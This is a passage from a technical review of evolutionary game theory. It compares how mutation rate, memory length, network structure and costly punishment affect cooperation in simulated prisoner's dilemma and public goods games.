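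The variation does not have to be heritable. Tkadlec and colleagues also let players sometimes use a random strategy in a game without passing it on. The valley and the hump still appeared, but the effect was weaker. With the three strategies above, such variation could replace mutation when the cost was 0.6 of the benefit, but at 0.7 it never raised cooperation above one half. Agents in the heuristic model vary in this way too, because their probabilities of cooperating never quite reach 0 or 1. But a reliable agent slips in about one in 600 decisions in the worked example, which is probably too rare to replace mutation.

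Mutation may also slow the unravelling of cooperation in games of known length. According to Tkadlec and colleagues, McNamara, Barta and Houston modelled this in 2004 with a game that ends at the first defection, in which each player cooperates up to a chosen round and then defects. Players evolved to defect almost at once when mutations were rare, but cooperated for longer when mutations were common, because defecting early meant losing the gains from partners who would have continued. If heuristic agents could count rounds, frequent mutation might therefore help them cooperate even without the lattice.

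### Larger populations

Tkadlec and colleagues simulated only 100 or 200 players because every player played every other. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, made larger populations feasible to simulate by having each player choose one random partner per generation. Most players remembered their own and their partner's moves from the previous round. Mutants could have any strategy in the full range, but were more likely to have cooperation probabilities close to 0 or 1.

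The detailed tests of the mutation rate used a donation game in which the cost of cooperating was 95% of the benefit. With 1,000 players and strong selection, the population was in a cooperative state more than 90% of the time at a mutation rate of about 0.0003, and nearly all the time at rates between 0.005 and 0.05. Above 0.05, the population got stuck at intermediate payoffs because mutation changed strategies faster than selection could preserve the good ones. This limit is called an error threshold. With 100 players, cooperation peaked at a rate near 0.014, and the peak was lower and much narrower than with 1,000.

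Nowak measured how long the population stayed in each state, using somewhat weaker selection. At the lowest mutation rates, a defecting population took around 100,000 generations to escape defection, because reciprocators first had to arise by mutation. At a rate of 0.005, it took a few hundred generations. The effect of mutation on the length of cooperative periods depended on population size. With 100 players, more mutation always shortened them. With 1,000, they were longest at a mutation rate of about 0.0003, lasting about 50,000 generations, 2.5 times as long as when mutations were very rare. Nowak's explanation is that a large population can hold a diverse community of cooperators, which slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation, while in a small population the same mutants mainly disrupt cooperation.

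Very strong selection can also hinder cooperation. When players almost never copied anyone who earned less, 1,000 players needed a mutation rate of about 0.006 before they cooperated most of the time, compared with 0.0001 under more moderate selection. A population that never makes copying mistakes has trouble leaving defection, so it needs more mutants.

Besides the prisoner's dilemma, Nowak examined the snowdrift game, where the best reply is the opposite of the partner's move, the stag hunt, where it is the same move, and the harmony game, where cooperating is always better. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 0.01, strategies that remember two rounds reached the maximum payoff in all four types of game, including games where the maximum comes from taking turns at defecting. Strategies that remember one round also reached it, except in many snowdrift games that reward taking turns.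 There they tended to settle on rules in which one player keeps the better role for a long time, and the efficient rule of swapping roles every round could not invade.

The heuristic model has a population of 1,024, about the size at which Nowak found that the benefit of mutation became large. The comparison is inexact because a lattice agent competes with only a few others for each site, so chance matters more locally than in a well-mixed population of the same size.

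### Mutation in other lattice models

Two other groups have varied mutation on a square grid, and their results seem to contradict each other. Champagne-Ruel and Charbonneau (2022), in *A Mutation Threshold for Cooperative Takeover*, found that more mutation helps cooperation over a wide range of mutation rates. They study the origin of life, and their players represent simple molecules that may help one another replicate. They filled a grid of 128 by 128 sites with equal numbers of unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and tit-for-tat players. In each of 500 generations, every player played 2,000 rounds with each of its eight neighbours, and then every site took the strategy of the highest scorer in its neighbourhood.

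Players sometimes made the opposite of the move their strategy required, and each had its own error rate, which it passed on with its strategy. In this model, mutation could raise or lower the error rate but not change the strategy, so it could not bring back a lost strategy or create reciprocators in a population of defectors.

Mutation helps cooperation by letting tit-for-tat become more accurate. If two tit-for-tat players each make a mistake once in 10,000 moves, about a third of such pairs will have at least one mistake over 2,000 rounds. The first mistake ends their steady cooperation, since neither forgives. If their error rates fall to one in 100,000, only 4% of pairs have a mistake. More accurate tit-for-tat players therefore earn more and spread. In these simulations, tit-for-tat took over the whole grid when the mutation rate exceeded about 0.01 and stayed dominant until cooperation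 broke down at around 0.8. Champagne-Ruel and Charbonneau compare the breakdown with the error threshold that Manfred Eigen described for replicating molecules. When they randomised neighbourhoods across the whole grid, tit-for-tat did not take over.

The lower threshold may be partly due to the length of the runs. In 500 generations, a line of descent mutates about five times at a mutation rate of 0.01, but at 0.0001 only about one line in twenty mutates at all. At low mutation rates, error rates may not have had time to fall. Champagne-Ruel and Charbonneau found that the threshold depended on the size of each change as well as its frequency, as one would expect if the total amount of change matters. Runs a thousand times as long, as in the heuristic model, might show a takeover at much lower mutation rates.

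Ichinose, Satotani and Sayama (2018), in *How mutation alters the evolutionary dynamics of cooperation on networks*, reached the opposite conclusion with players who have no memory. Each plays the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours and always cooperates or always defects, and a mutation switches it to the other strategy. The temptation to defect was tiny, with T = 1.005, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.005, and players copied neighbours under the Fermi rule. Each network had about 1,000 players, with four neighbours on average:

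| Network | Cooperators without mutation | Cooperators at a mutation rate of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 55% | 28% |
| Random regular network | 58% | 41% |

Cooperators in this model survive only in clusters, and mutation puts defectors in the middle of them. A defector surrounded by four cooperators earns 4.02, while a neighbour it exploits earns 2.995 even if its other three partners cooperate. Under the copying rule in these simulations, the neighbour will almost certainly copy the defector whenever the two are compared, so one mutant can start to break up a cluster from the inside.

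Ichinose and colleagues also tested scale-free networks, in which a few players, the hubs, have many neighbours. Cooperation was most vulnerable to mutation on these networks, although the temptation to defect was also larger than on the others. Without mutation, the population ended up all cooperating or all defecting, depending mostly on how many players cooperated at the start. When 80% did, cooperation reached an average of 97%. With a mutation rate of 0.01, it ended at about 48% whatever the starting level. A cooperative hub supports many neighbours, and once mutation turns it into a defector, cooperation has little chance of recovering.

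Very high mutation rates, such as 0.1, raised the share of cooperators again on the lattice and the random regular networks. This rise came from mutation rather than selection, because switching strategies at random pulls any population towards an even split, whatever the payoffs. Random switching also explains the cooperation in the heuristic model without memory and the cooperation level of one half that Tkadlec and colleagues found at u = 1.

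The two lattice studies are compatible because only one lets players retaliate. A cluster of tit-for-tat players stops a mutant defector from spreading, and can even benefit from a steady trickle of such mutants because they expose neighbours that have become too lenient. Players without memory cannot retaliate, so every mutant defector reduces cooperation.

### What counts as a mutation

These studies all report a mutation rate, but the rates measure different things:

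| Study | What a mutation does | Population | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardoso and colleagues | Flips one bit of the heuristic | 1,024 on a lattice or random regular network | High at 0.05, negligible at 1 |
| Tkadlec and colleagues | Replaces the strategy with a random one | 100 or 200, well-mixed | Best between 0.01 and 0.03 for 100 reactive players |
| Nowak | Replaces the strategy with a random one, often close to deterministic | 100 to 100,000, well-mixed | With 1,000 players, best between 0.005 and 0.05 |
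| Champagne-Ruel and Charbonneau | Changes the inherited error rate | 16,384 on a lattice | Tit-for-tat dominates from about 0.01 to 0.8 |
| Ichinose and colleagues | Switches between cooperating and defecting | About 1,000 on networks | Harmful, except that very high rates add cooperators at random |

The worked example allows a rough conversion between the first three rows. Since 6 of the agent's 40 possible flips change its type, a mutation probability of 0.05 gives each newborn about a 0.0075 chance of belonging to a new type, and a probability of 1 gives it a 0.15 chance. A chance of 0.0075 lies in the range where Nowak's larger populations cooperate nearly all the time, and just below the best rates for 100 reactive players. A chance of 0.15 is beyond Nowak's error threshold and in the region of Tkadlec and colleagues' valley. The conversion is based on a single set of genes, and the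 models differ in payoffs, copying rule and population structure. Still, a rate of 0.05, which seems high for a model with random replacement, is quite moderate when most mutations are slight.

The kind of mutation can matter as much as its frequency. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, compared two kinds in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with everything else the same. Each of the eight possible strategies has three bits, which specify the first move, the reply to cooperation and the reply to defection. Uniform mutation produces any of the other seven strategies with equal probability, while bitwise mutation changes one bit and so can produce only three of them.

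With uniform mutation, tit-for-tat was by far the most common strategy unless selection was very strong. With bitwise mutation, it was the most common over a much smaller range of selection strengths, unconditional defectors overtook it at much weaker selection, and the population cooperated less of the time. These results come from a well-mixed population with rare mutations, but the kind of mutation also affected the results of simulations with more frequent mutations.

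Tit-for-tat cooperates on the first move and in reply to cooperation, whereas an unconditional defector defects in both cases, so their three-bit codes differ in two bits. Uniform mutation turns one defecting mutant in seven directly into tit-for-tat, but bitwise mutation never does. With bitwise mutation, the best route from defection leads through suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies its partner. Among defectors, this strategy behaves and earns the same as they do, so it can spread only by chance, and tit-for-tat can invade only afterwards. The way back is shorter because unconditional cooperation differs from tit-for-tat in one bit, so bitwise mutation produces it from tit-for-tat in one case out of three instead of one in seven.

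Nowak's results agree with this. Mutants could come from anywhere in the strategy space, but cooperation did well only when the draw favoured probabilities near 0 and 1. Without that bias, many games stayed at low payoffs. The heuristic model's encoding has a similar bias, because the logistic function flattens out at large scores. If all genes are random, about two thirds of agents cooperate with a steady cooperator either more than 95% or less than 5% of the time. Only a tenth would if they drew that probability evenly from 0 to 1.

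In the main respect, however, the heuristic model resembles García and Traulsen's bitwise case, and its mutations probably make reciprocity harder to find than random replacement would. How much harder depends on how extreme the defectors' genes are. An agent with all five genes at −128 is at least five flips away from cooperating reliably with a steady cooperator. A milder defector, with constant −60, direct −20, indirect −10, payoff 0 and punishment −50, is only one flip away. Flipping the top bit of its direct gene raises its cooperation with a steady cooperator to 87%, and it still defects against defectors. But it also defects against 95% of strangers, much like suspicious tit-for-tat, and needs further flips to cooperate on first meeting.

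## Does longer memory produce more cooperation?

In simulations by Cardoso and colleagues, which covered memories of 0 to 5 rounds, agents with longer memories cooperated more and kept cooperating at higher mutation rates. Agents without memory mostly defected, while agents with memory cooperated at low mutation rates. Cardoso and colleagues suggest that a longer memory lets agents build more complex heuristics, which seem to favour cooperation.

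The gain in cooperation from no memory to one round is the easiest to explain, because an agent that remembers nothing can't retaliate. The gain also appeared in the version with payoffs close to Nowak and May's, where one round of memory was enough to sustain cooperation up to a temptation of nearly T = 2.

That version is a less severe test than it looks. With P = 0.01, mutual defection yields a hundredth of the payoff from mutual cooperation, compared with a third under the main payoffs, so retaliation hurts defectors much more. At T = 2, a lone defector among tit-for-tat players would leave an average of 0.04 copies, against 0.43 with the main payoffs. Each of two adjacent tit-for-tat players among defectors would leave 3.4 copies instead of 1.31. A harder test would raise P towards R, making mutual defection almost as good as mutual cooperation. Cardoso and colleagues also ran this test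 only for memories of zero and one round, so the evidence for longer memories comes from one set of payoffs.

### What else changes with memory length

A longer memory gives agents more information, but in this model it also changes how often each gene mutates and how firmly agents decide. The analysis below is not from the paper.

Remembering five rounds instead of one lengthens the chromosome from 5 genes to 21, but each mutation still flips only one bit, so any given gene mutates 4.2 times less often. Even when every newborn mutates, a five-round agent's genes each change only as often as a one-round agent's do at a mutation probability of 0.24. Some of the apparent resistance to mutation may therefore come from this lower mutation rate per gene.

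A longer memory also adds terms to the score. The terms partly cancel, but their sum still tends to fall further from zero as more are added, and the logistic curve turns scores far from zero into near-certain moves. The last column below gives the share of random rules that would either cooperate or defect with a probability above 95% against a steady cooperator.

| Memory length | Genes | Bits | A given gene mutates, at a mutation probability of 0.05 | Random rules that are nearly certain of their move |
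|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | Once in 20 generations | 54% |
| 1 | 5 | 40 | Once in 100 | 68% |
| 2 | 9 | 72 | Once in 180 | 74% |
| 3 | 13 | 104 | Once in 260 | 78% |
| 4 | 17 | 136 | Once in 340 | 81% |
| 5 | 21 | 168 | Once in 420 | 83% |

Large scores also make a mutation less likely to change the type of an agent's offspring. If the agent from the worked decision remembered five rounds and used the same four genes for each, then once its memory was full it would score 40 + 5 × 88 = 480 against a steady cooperator and 40 − 5 × 114 = −530 against a steady defector. One flip changes a gene by at most 128, so none of the 168 possible flips would change the agent's type. With one round of memory, 6 of the 40 possible flips do.

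Evolved agents would have less protection than the example implies. A flip in the constant response would still matter in the first few rounds, when most of the memory is blank. Selection also does not remove flips that make no difference, so they would accumulate over generations and shrink the margin.

Some of the benefit probably comes from the extra information. If a neighbour that normally cooperates defects once by accident, the five-round agent's score drops only to 40 + 4 × 88 − 84 = 308, and it keeps cooperating. The one-round agent would retaliate and start about ten rounds of alternation. But the gain is small, because two one-round agents would alternate in roughly five rounds out of a hundred. This lowers each one's score by about half a point out of 60 if the same happens with all four neighbours.

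The five-round agent's leniency also leaves it open to exploitation. It retaliates only when at least three of the last five moves were defections. A neighbour that defects against it at random, with a 20% chance each round, would trigger retaliation only 6% of the time. As long as the agent kept cooperating, the neighbour would earn an average of 0.68 per game (before the division by four), compared with 0.6 for a steady cooperator. Selection would favour stricter genes, and it is unclear how much forgiveness would be left.

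Longer memory also makes useful rules more common. About 19% of random five-round chromosomes are conditional cooperators, compared with about 13% of one-round ones. The constant response pushes an agent to treat everybody alike, and it has less influence when the agent has more information about its neighbour.

Agents in the model store up to 20 facts about each neighbour, remember them perfectly and use them with no loss of payoff. If remembering five rounds instead of one reduced an agent's payoff by more than half a point per generation, the loss would exceed everything the agents in the example could gain from avoiding alternation.

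Four further runs would separate these effects:

| Run | What it would show |
|---|---|
| One-round agents with 16 extra genes that mutate but never affect a decision | How much of the gain comes from a lower mutation rate per gene |
| Five-round agents whose memory holds five copies of the last round | Whether older rounds contribute anything |
| Five-round agents with the steepness of the logistic curve cut from 0.05 to about 0.026 | How much of the gain comes from more certain decisions |
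| Five-round agents that pay a fee for each remembered round | Whether the gain is worth its cost |

The first run needs no new simulation, because extra genes that do nothing only divide the mutation probability by 4.2. Five-round agents at any mutation probability can therefore be compared with one-round agents at a probability 4.2 times lower. The second run is the most informative, because its agents have the same chromosome length, number of terms and mutation rate as real five-round agents. If they cooperated just as much, the benefit of longer memory would not come from remembering more.

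### A threshold for repeated games on networks

Theory for simpler strategies avoids the problem of chromosome length, because a mutant takes a random strategy from a fixed set. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, studied the repeated donation game on networks. Agents play their neighbours, and a randomly chosen agent then usually copies one of its neighbours, with fitter neighbours more likely to serve as models. Sun and colleagues asked how large the benefit b must be, relative to the cost c, for more than half of all moves to be cooperative in the long run. The threshold is

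b/c = (Lτ + 1)/(τ + L).

τ depends on the network and equals the threshold for a game played only once. L depends on the set of strategies, the length of the game and the error rate. When τ and L are both above 1, repetition helps more as L gets smaller. If L is infinite, repetition does not help and the threshold stays at τ.

If games go on forever and nobody makes mistakes, the threshold L is 5 for deterministic reactive strategies, which respond only to the partner's last move. It is 529/239, or about 2.2, for deterministic memory-1 strategies, which also respond to the player's own last move. Simulations on networks of 50 agents confirmed both thresholds.

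The formula makes it possible to estimate thresholds for the heuristic model's grid. For a network of N agents with k neighbours each, the standard result for copying of this kind is

τ = (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

With N = 1,024 and k = 4, τ is 1,022/254, or about 4.02. Two checks support the formula. In a very large population it reduces to k, which gives the condition b/c > k for one-shot games. If everyone is everyone else's neighbour (k = N − 1), it gives −(N − 1), the value Sun and colleagues state for a well-mixed population.

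| Population of 1,024 | One-shot game | Reactive strategies (L = 5) | Memory-1 strategies (L ≈ 2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with four neighbours | 4.02 | 2.34 | 1.59 |
| Well-mixed | Cooperation never favoured | 5.02 | 2.22 |

In a large well-mixed population, the threshold is therefore close to L. The grid more than halves it for reactive strategies but lowers it by only about 30% for memory-1 strategies. Repetition and the grid partly substitute for each other, as in the invasion calculation for tit-for-tat. Remembering one's own last move as well as the partner's helps both in well-mixed populations and on the grid.

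L keeps falling as strategies take more past rounds into account, if relationships last long enough. When games are likely to end soon, players have too little history to use, and shorter memories do as well or better. Relationships in the heuristic model last 100 rounds, which counts as long. Sun and colleagues also found that deterministic strategies generally support more cooperation than probabilistic ones. Long-memory heuristics might therefore succeed because their decisions are more certain, rather than because they remember more.

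These thresholds assume that selection is weak, meaning payoffs only slightly affect who copies whom, and that new strategies appear very rarely. The heuristic model has strong selection and, at its most cooperative settings, frequent mutation. The thresholds also mark only where cooperation passes one half, so crossing one does not imply a highly cooperative population.

Mistakes limit the result further. With any error rate above zero, L for deterministic reactive strategies jumps from 5 to infinity, so the grid's threshold returns to 4.02. This is probably because two tit-for-tat players who sometimes err cooperate only half the time in an endless game, however rare the errors are. Tit-for-tat then raises average cooperation no more than a random strategy would. For deterministic memory-1 strategies, L stays positive at low error rates but turns negative at higher ones, so repetition then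 hinders cooperation.

The sudden jump depends on games lasting forever. Agents like the one in the worked decision make a mistake in about one in 600 decisions, so about 70% of pairs that start well would get through a 100-round generation without one. Reciprocity among them would lose some, but not all, of its advantage.

### Longer memory in well-mixed populations

Most other work on memory length assumes that anybody may meet anybody. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, looked for partner strategies. These are never the first to defect, and no opponent can do better against them than by always cooperating. In the donation game, a player who only counts the partner's defections in the last n rounds uses a partner strategy if it always cooperates after none and, after k defections, cooperates with a probability of at most

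1 − (k/n) × (c/b).

In a donation game where the benefit is twice the cost, a player with one round of memory can cooperate at most half the time after a defection and still count as a partner. With five rounds of memory, each remembered defection lowers the limit by 10 percentage points, to 80% after two. The five-round agent in the example above would cooperate almost every time after two defections, so it would be too generous to count as a partner.

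Glynatsi and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 players with memories of one to three rounds and rare mutations. Cooperation rose with memory length when strategies could react to the order of the partner's moves, but rose much less when they could only count moves. The strategies that evolved were also stricter about a defection in the last round than about a defection two rounds earlier, although both count equally in the conditions for partner strategies.

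A heuristic falls between these two kinds of strategy. It has separate genes for each remembered round, so unlike a counting strategy, it can give recent defections more weight. But it adds up its cues and can't respond specially to a particular sequence. If longer memory works the same way in the heuristic model, the gain from it should fall between the gains for the other two.

Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, explain why longer memory should help. It increases the proportion of cooperative strategies that no defecting mutant can invade. It does not produce better strategies, since a strategy with one round of memory can already hold its own against opponents with much longer memories. Players with longer memories can punish rare deviations from the usual behaviour more effectively. This matters in a cooperative population, where a rare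 defector loses the cooperation it would otherwise receive, but much less in a population of defectors, where the punishment for rare cooperation is the defection that would have happened anyway.

They also let memory length evolve. Each of ten players started with one round of memory, and mutations could add or remove a round. Players contributed to a common pool, and every contribution of 1 produced 1.2 to share equally. In two-player games, the contributor and the partner each get 0.6, so the partner gains 1.5 times what the contributor loses. Defectors dominated at first, but memories grew longer, cooperators took over, and average payoffs rose five- to tenfold. An intermediate memory length evolved even when memory was costly. When all ten played in one group, memory grew to only two rounds in 50,000 generations and defectors stayed in the majority.

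The heuristic model's agents play each neighbour separately, so they resemble Stewart and Plotkin's pairs. Longer memory spread among those pairs because it helped players invade populations that had drifted away from robust strategies. But Stewart and Plotkin's model had no spatial structure, and its populations were about a hundredth the size of the heuristic model's.

Other comparisons found that longer memory helped less. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) tested both kinds of strategy in populations of 100. Without memory, players defected. Memory-1 strategies generally produced more cooperation than reactive ones, and nearly everyone used win-stay lose-shift when selection was strong and cooperating reduced a player's payoff only slightly. This advantage would not carry over to the heuristic model, whose agents can't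 encode that rule.

More complex rules did not always produce more cooperation in these comparisons. When cooperating reduced a player's own payoff only slightly, players who could choose any probability of cooperating cooperated less than players limited to deterministic memory-1 rules, because the wider choice allowed slightly different mutants that were easier to exploit. Baek and colleagues also found that cooperation rose when mutants were likely to have probabilities near 0 or 1, most clearly when errors were very rare. In the heuristic model, mutants' probabilities move toward 0 or 1 as memory grows, which is another reason to run the control with a flatter logistic curve.

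### Memory where partners also compete

Murase and Baek (2023), in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, found that the value of memory depended on population structure. They compared memories of one and three rounds in the donation game, with a cost of 1 and a benefit b. Memory length made little difference in well-mixed populations, but with eight players and b = 6, cooperation was nearly 100% with one round of memory and about 80% with three. No one-round mutant could threaten win-stay lose-shift, while the larger set of three-round strategies included some that could. These results are consistent with Nowak's for large well-mixed populations, where one round was enough to resolve every prisoner's dilemma and only some snowdrift games needed two.

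Murase and Baek then divided the population into a thousand groups of two. Players played only with their partner but sometimes copied someone from another group. With one round of memory, cooperation stayed at an intermediate level. With three rounds, it came close to 100% even when the benefit was low.

A successful strategy in such a population must not earn less than its partner within the group, or the partner's strategy will replace it. It must also cooperate fully with copies of itself, because players from other groups copy high earners. Win-stay lose-shift cooperates with itself but loses to a steady defector within the group, while unconditional defection never earns less than its partner but earns little. The strategies that meet both conditions, which Murase and Baek call friendly rivals, do not exist with one round of memory. With three rounds they make up only about one strategy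 in 2.5 million, but they still evolved and persisted.

Neighbours on a lattice are also both partners and competitors, so a longer memory could plausibly bring the same benefit there. This benefit is unlikely to appear in the heuristic model, though, because the heuristics can't remember their own moves. Among strategies with up to three rounds of memory, every friendly rival must remember some of its own moves as well as its partner's. If longer memory raises cooperation in the heuristic model, it probably does so in some other way. Adding genes for the agent's own moves would test whether friendly rivals can evolve on a lattice.

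Lattice studies with simpler rules also give mixed results. In *Recorded punishment promotes cooperation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (2011), longer memory helped cooperators survive, but only when players also punished defectors. Without punishment, cooperators died out at every memory length. *Memory-Based Snowdrift Game on Networks* varied memory length on grids with four and eight neighbours. Memory length changed how much players cooperated but not the payoffs at which cooperation jumped between levels. On the eight-neighbour grid, longer memory sometimes lowered cooperation. These snowdrift results may not carry over to the prisoner's dilemma, because the best reply to a defector in the snowdrift game is to cooperate.

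### When memory lengths compete

In each run of the heuristic model, all agents have the same memory length, so the sweep can't show whether agents with longer memories would spread among agents with shorter ones. Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022), in *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, studied such contests between two players. For example, one player might use only unconditional strategies while the other could use any memory-1 strategy. The players took turns trying random new strategies from their own sets and usually kept those that gave them a higher payoff. The table shows the first-named player's average payoff minus the second's, with the benefit of cooperation set to 1. A negative number means that the second player, who had the smaller set of strategies, got the higher payoff.

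| Cost of cooperating | Memory-1 against reactive | Memory-1 against unconditional | Reactive against unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.007 | +0.081 | +0.140 |
| 0.2 | −0.025 | +0.063 | +0.108 |
| 0.5 | −0.051 | −0.003 | +0.026 |
| 0.7 | −0.038 | −0.010 | +0.009 |

Reactive players beat memory-1 players at every cost of cooperation. When the cost was high, memory-1 players lost even to opponents with no memory. Schmid and colleagues' explanation is that a player with fewer possible strategies finds a defecting one sooner, which helps when cooperation is hard to achieve.

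Two memory-1 players nevertheless earned more together than two reactive players, who earned more than two unconditional ones. Choosing how much memory to use can therefore be a social dilemma, because both players would be better off with more but each has a reason to use less. A population-wide comparison like the heuristic model's would show the shared benefit but not the incentive to use less. However, these contests involve only two players, and memory did grow longer in Stewart and Plotkin's model, where strategies spread through a population. On a lattice with mixed memory lengths, selection could favour either longer or shorter memory, because agents with longer memories would have neighbours like themselves but would also compete for sites with shorter-memory neighbours.

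### Remembering payoffs instead of moves

Everything so far concerns memory for moves, which a player uses to decide whether to cooperate. Players who learn by imitation also need to remember payoffs to judge which strategies do well. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2024), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, point out that many models assume players remember only one round of moves but learn from their average earnings over every round and every partner.

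They simulated populations of 100 with reactive strategies and rare mutations, and changed only what players knew when they compared earnings:

| Payoffs used for learning | Cooperation when b/c = 3 | Cooperation when b/c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all rounds and partners | 52% | 98% |
| Last round with one partner | 37% | 51% |

The reason is how generous a cooperative population can be. Suppose nearly everyone cooperates with cooperators and forgives a defection with probability q, and a single defector appears in a very long game. In the last round, the defector earns b with probability q and nothing otherwise, while the others earn b − c. If players compare only these last payoffs and nearly always copy whoever earned more, the defector has the advantage whenever it was forgiven, so cooperation can resist it only if q is below one half, however large the benefit is. If players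 know the average payoffs, q can be as high as 1 − c/b, which is 0.9 when the benefit is ten times the cost.

A little more payoff memory makes a large difference. If players remember two rounds and the benefit is more than twice the cost, the defector looks better only if it received cooperation in both rounds. The probability of this is q², so q can be as high as 0.71. In the simulations, players who remembered two or more payoffs, from one partner or from two, cooperated nearly as much as players who knew the full average.

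In *Effect of memory on the prisoner's dilemma game in a square lattice* (2008), players considered earlier payoffs when changing strategy. The outcome depended on how much weight those payoffs had and on the values in the payoff matrix.

In the heuristic model, memory length limits only the past moves and other facts that agents use to make decisions. Copying always depends on an agent's total earnings from 400 games, even for agents that remember nothing. If copying represents reproduction, this requires no memory, because an organism that earns more has more offspring. If copying represents imitation, agents with one round of memory must somehow know what each neighbour earned over a hundred rounds.

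This assumption may matter less on a lattice than in a well-mixed population. Each agent plays four partners every round, so one lucky game is less misleading. The evolved heuristics are also mostly strict with defectors. If agents copied based on the last round alone, a lone defector among tit-for-tat players would leave 0.41 copies on average, close to the 0.43 it leaves when all 100 rounds count.

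## What does costly punishment do on a lattice?

In the heuristic model, agents punish defectors by withholding cooperation, which benefits them as long as the neighbour keeps defecting. Economists and biologists usually use "punishment" for the harsher practice of costly punishment, in which a player pays a fee to fine a defector, lowering both players' payoffs.

Fines are most useful in groups. A player who retaliates against a defector by no longer contributing to a common project also hurts the other contributors, whereas a fine hurts only the defector. But punishers pay a fee to impose fines, and cooperators who never punish, known as second-order free-riders, get the same protection without paying it. According to *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (2021), this advantage lets them eliminate the punishers, after which ordinary free-riders eliminate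 the cooperators.

Withholding cooperation does not create this problem, because an agent that stops cooperating with defectors earns more than one that continues.

### The spatial public goods game

In *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions* (2010), Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues put four types of player on a square lattice: cooperators, defectors, punishing cooperators and punishing defectors. Punishing defectors fine other defectors even though they contribute nothing themselves.

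Each player belongs to five overlapping groups of five, one centred on itself and one on each of its four neighbours. In every group, cooperators and punishing cooperators contribute 1 each. The contributions are multiplied by a synergy factor r and shared equally among all five members. A contributor gets back r/5 from its own contribution, so contributing lowers its own payoff when r is below 5 but raises the group's total payoff when r is above 1.

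Every punisher fines each defector in its group β/4 and pays a fee of γ/4 to do so. A defector therefore loses β in a group where all four others punish, and a punisher pays γ in a group where all four others defect. With N for the number of each type among the other four members, the payoffs from one group are:

| Type | Payoff from one group |
|---|---|
| Cooperator (C) | r(N_C + N_PC + 1)/5 − 1 |
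| Defector (D) | r(N_C + N_PC)/5 − β(N_PC + N_PD)/4 |
| Punishing cooperator (PC) | The cooperator's payoff − γ(N_D + N_PD)/4 |
| Punishing defector (PD) | The defector's payoff − γ(N_D + N_PD)/4 |

Players add up their payoffs from all five groups and copy their neighbours under the Fermi rule, with noise K = 0.5. The players have no memory. They contribute or not, and punish or not, in the same way towards everyone until they copy somebody else. At the start, each type fills a quarter of the grid.

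Without punishment, cooperators die out on this lattice when r is below 3.74. Above that they coexist with defectors, and above about 5.5 they take over.

### How punishers win without beating the free-riders

In a well-mixed population, everybody meets the same mixture of types. If r is 3.5 and the fine is 0.6, contributing loses 0.3 per group, while a defector pays an average fine of 0.6 times the share of punishers. Defecting therefore earns more than contributing whenever fewer than half the players punish. Punishers earn less than other cooperators as long as any defectors remain, which pushes their share down. Helbing and colleagues report that defectors win.

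On the lattice, it matters where a defector stands. The payoffs below follow from the formulas for r = 3.5, with a fine and a fee of 0.6 in the rows with punishment:

| Situation | Defector earns | Contributor next to it earns |
|---|---|---|
| One defector among cooperators | 14 | 11.1 |
| One defector among punishing cooperators | 11 | 10.8 |
| Straight front, cooperators against defectors | 4.9 | 7.6 |
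| Straight front, punishing cooperators against defectors | 3.85 | 6.55 |

On a straight front, contributors earn more than defectors, and punishment doesn't change the gap because each side loses 1.05 in fines or fees. But chance copying makes fronts ragged, and a defector with contributors on several sides earns a lot. Punishment reduces this advantage. A lone defector pays 3 in fines, while twelve punishers share the 3 in fees and none pays more than 0.3, so the defector's lead over its neighbours shrinks from 2.9 to 0.2.

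Punishers do badly when they are rare. A single cooperator among defectors earns −1.5, but a single punishing cooperator earns −4.5 because fining all its neighbors reduces its own payoff. Punishers therefore need other punishers nearby, which clusters on the lattice provide.

Helbing and colleagues show this in a run with r = 4.4 and a fine and fee of 0.1. One iteration gives each player, on average, one chance to be copied. After 10 iterations, defectors are the most common type. After 100, punishing defectors have nearly vanished and cooperators are the most common type. By iteration 500, cooperators and punishing cooperators occupy separate clusters with defectors between them.

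From then on, the two kinds of contributor rarely compete directly. Each has its own border with the defectors, who take sites from the cooperators and lose sites to the punishers. By iteration 2,000 the cooperators are gone, and a few defectors survive among a large majority of punishers. The cooperators, who are second-order free-riders, lose because they can't defend themselves once they live apart from the punishers.

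At high fines, the defectors can die out before the cooperators do. Cooperators and punishers then earn the same and copy each other at random, so their patches merge slowly. Some simulations needed up to ten million iterations on a 400 by 400 grid. Punishers still win because they are in the majority by the time the defectors disappear.

Brandt, Hauert and Sigmund (2003) had already studied groups of three on a lattice in *Punishment and reputation in spatial public goods games*. In *Reward & Punishment*, Hauert's (2007) tutorial on that model, punishment lowers the minimum r at which cooperation can survive. Cooperators and defectors also no longer coexist. Depending on the initial state, the population ends up as either all defectors or a frozen mixture of cooperators and punishers. Such a mixture can freeze only if players who earn the same never copy each other. Under the Fermi rule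 they copy each other half the time, so the slow merging can continue. In Brandt and colleagues' model, a small chance of learning who punishes was enough to break the tie between cooperators and punishers in the punishers' favour.

### Which fees and fines are enough?

At r = 3.5, cooperators who don't punish always die out. The other three types survive in different combinations, depending on the fee and the fine:

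| Fee γ | What survives as the fine β rises | Simulated example |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.51 | Defectors, then abruptly only punishing cooperators | Fee 0.6, fine 0.6: only punishing cooperators |
| 0.013 to 0.51 | Defectors, then defectors with punishing cooperators, then only punishing cooperators | Fee 0.2, fine 0.25 or 0.4: both types coexist |
| Below 0.013 | The same, plus a small region where the two punishing types coexist | Fee 0.005, fine 0.12: both punishing types |

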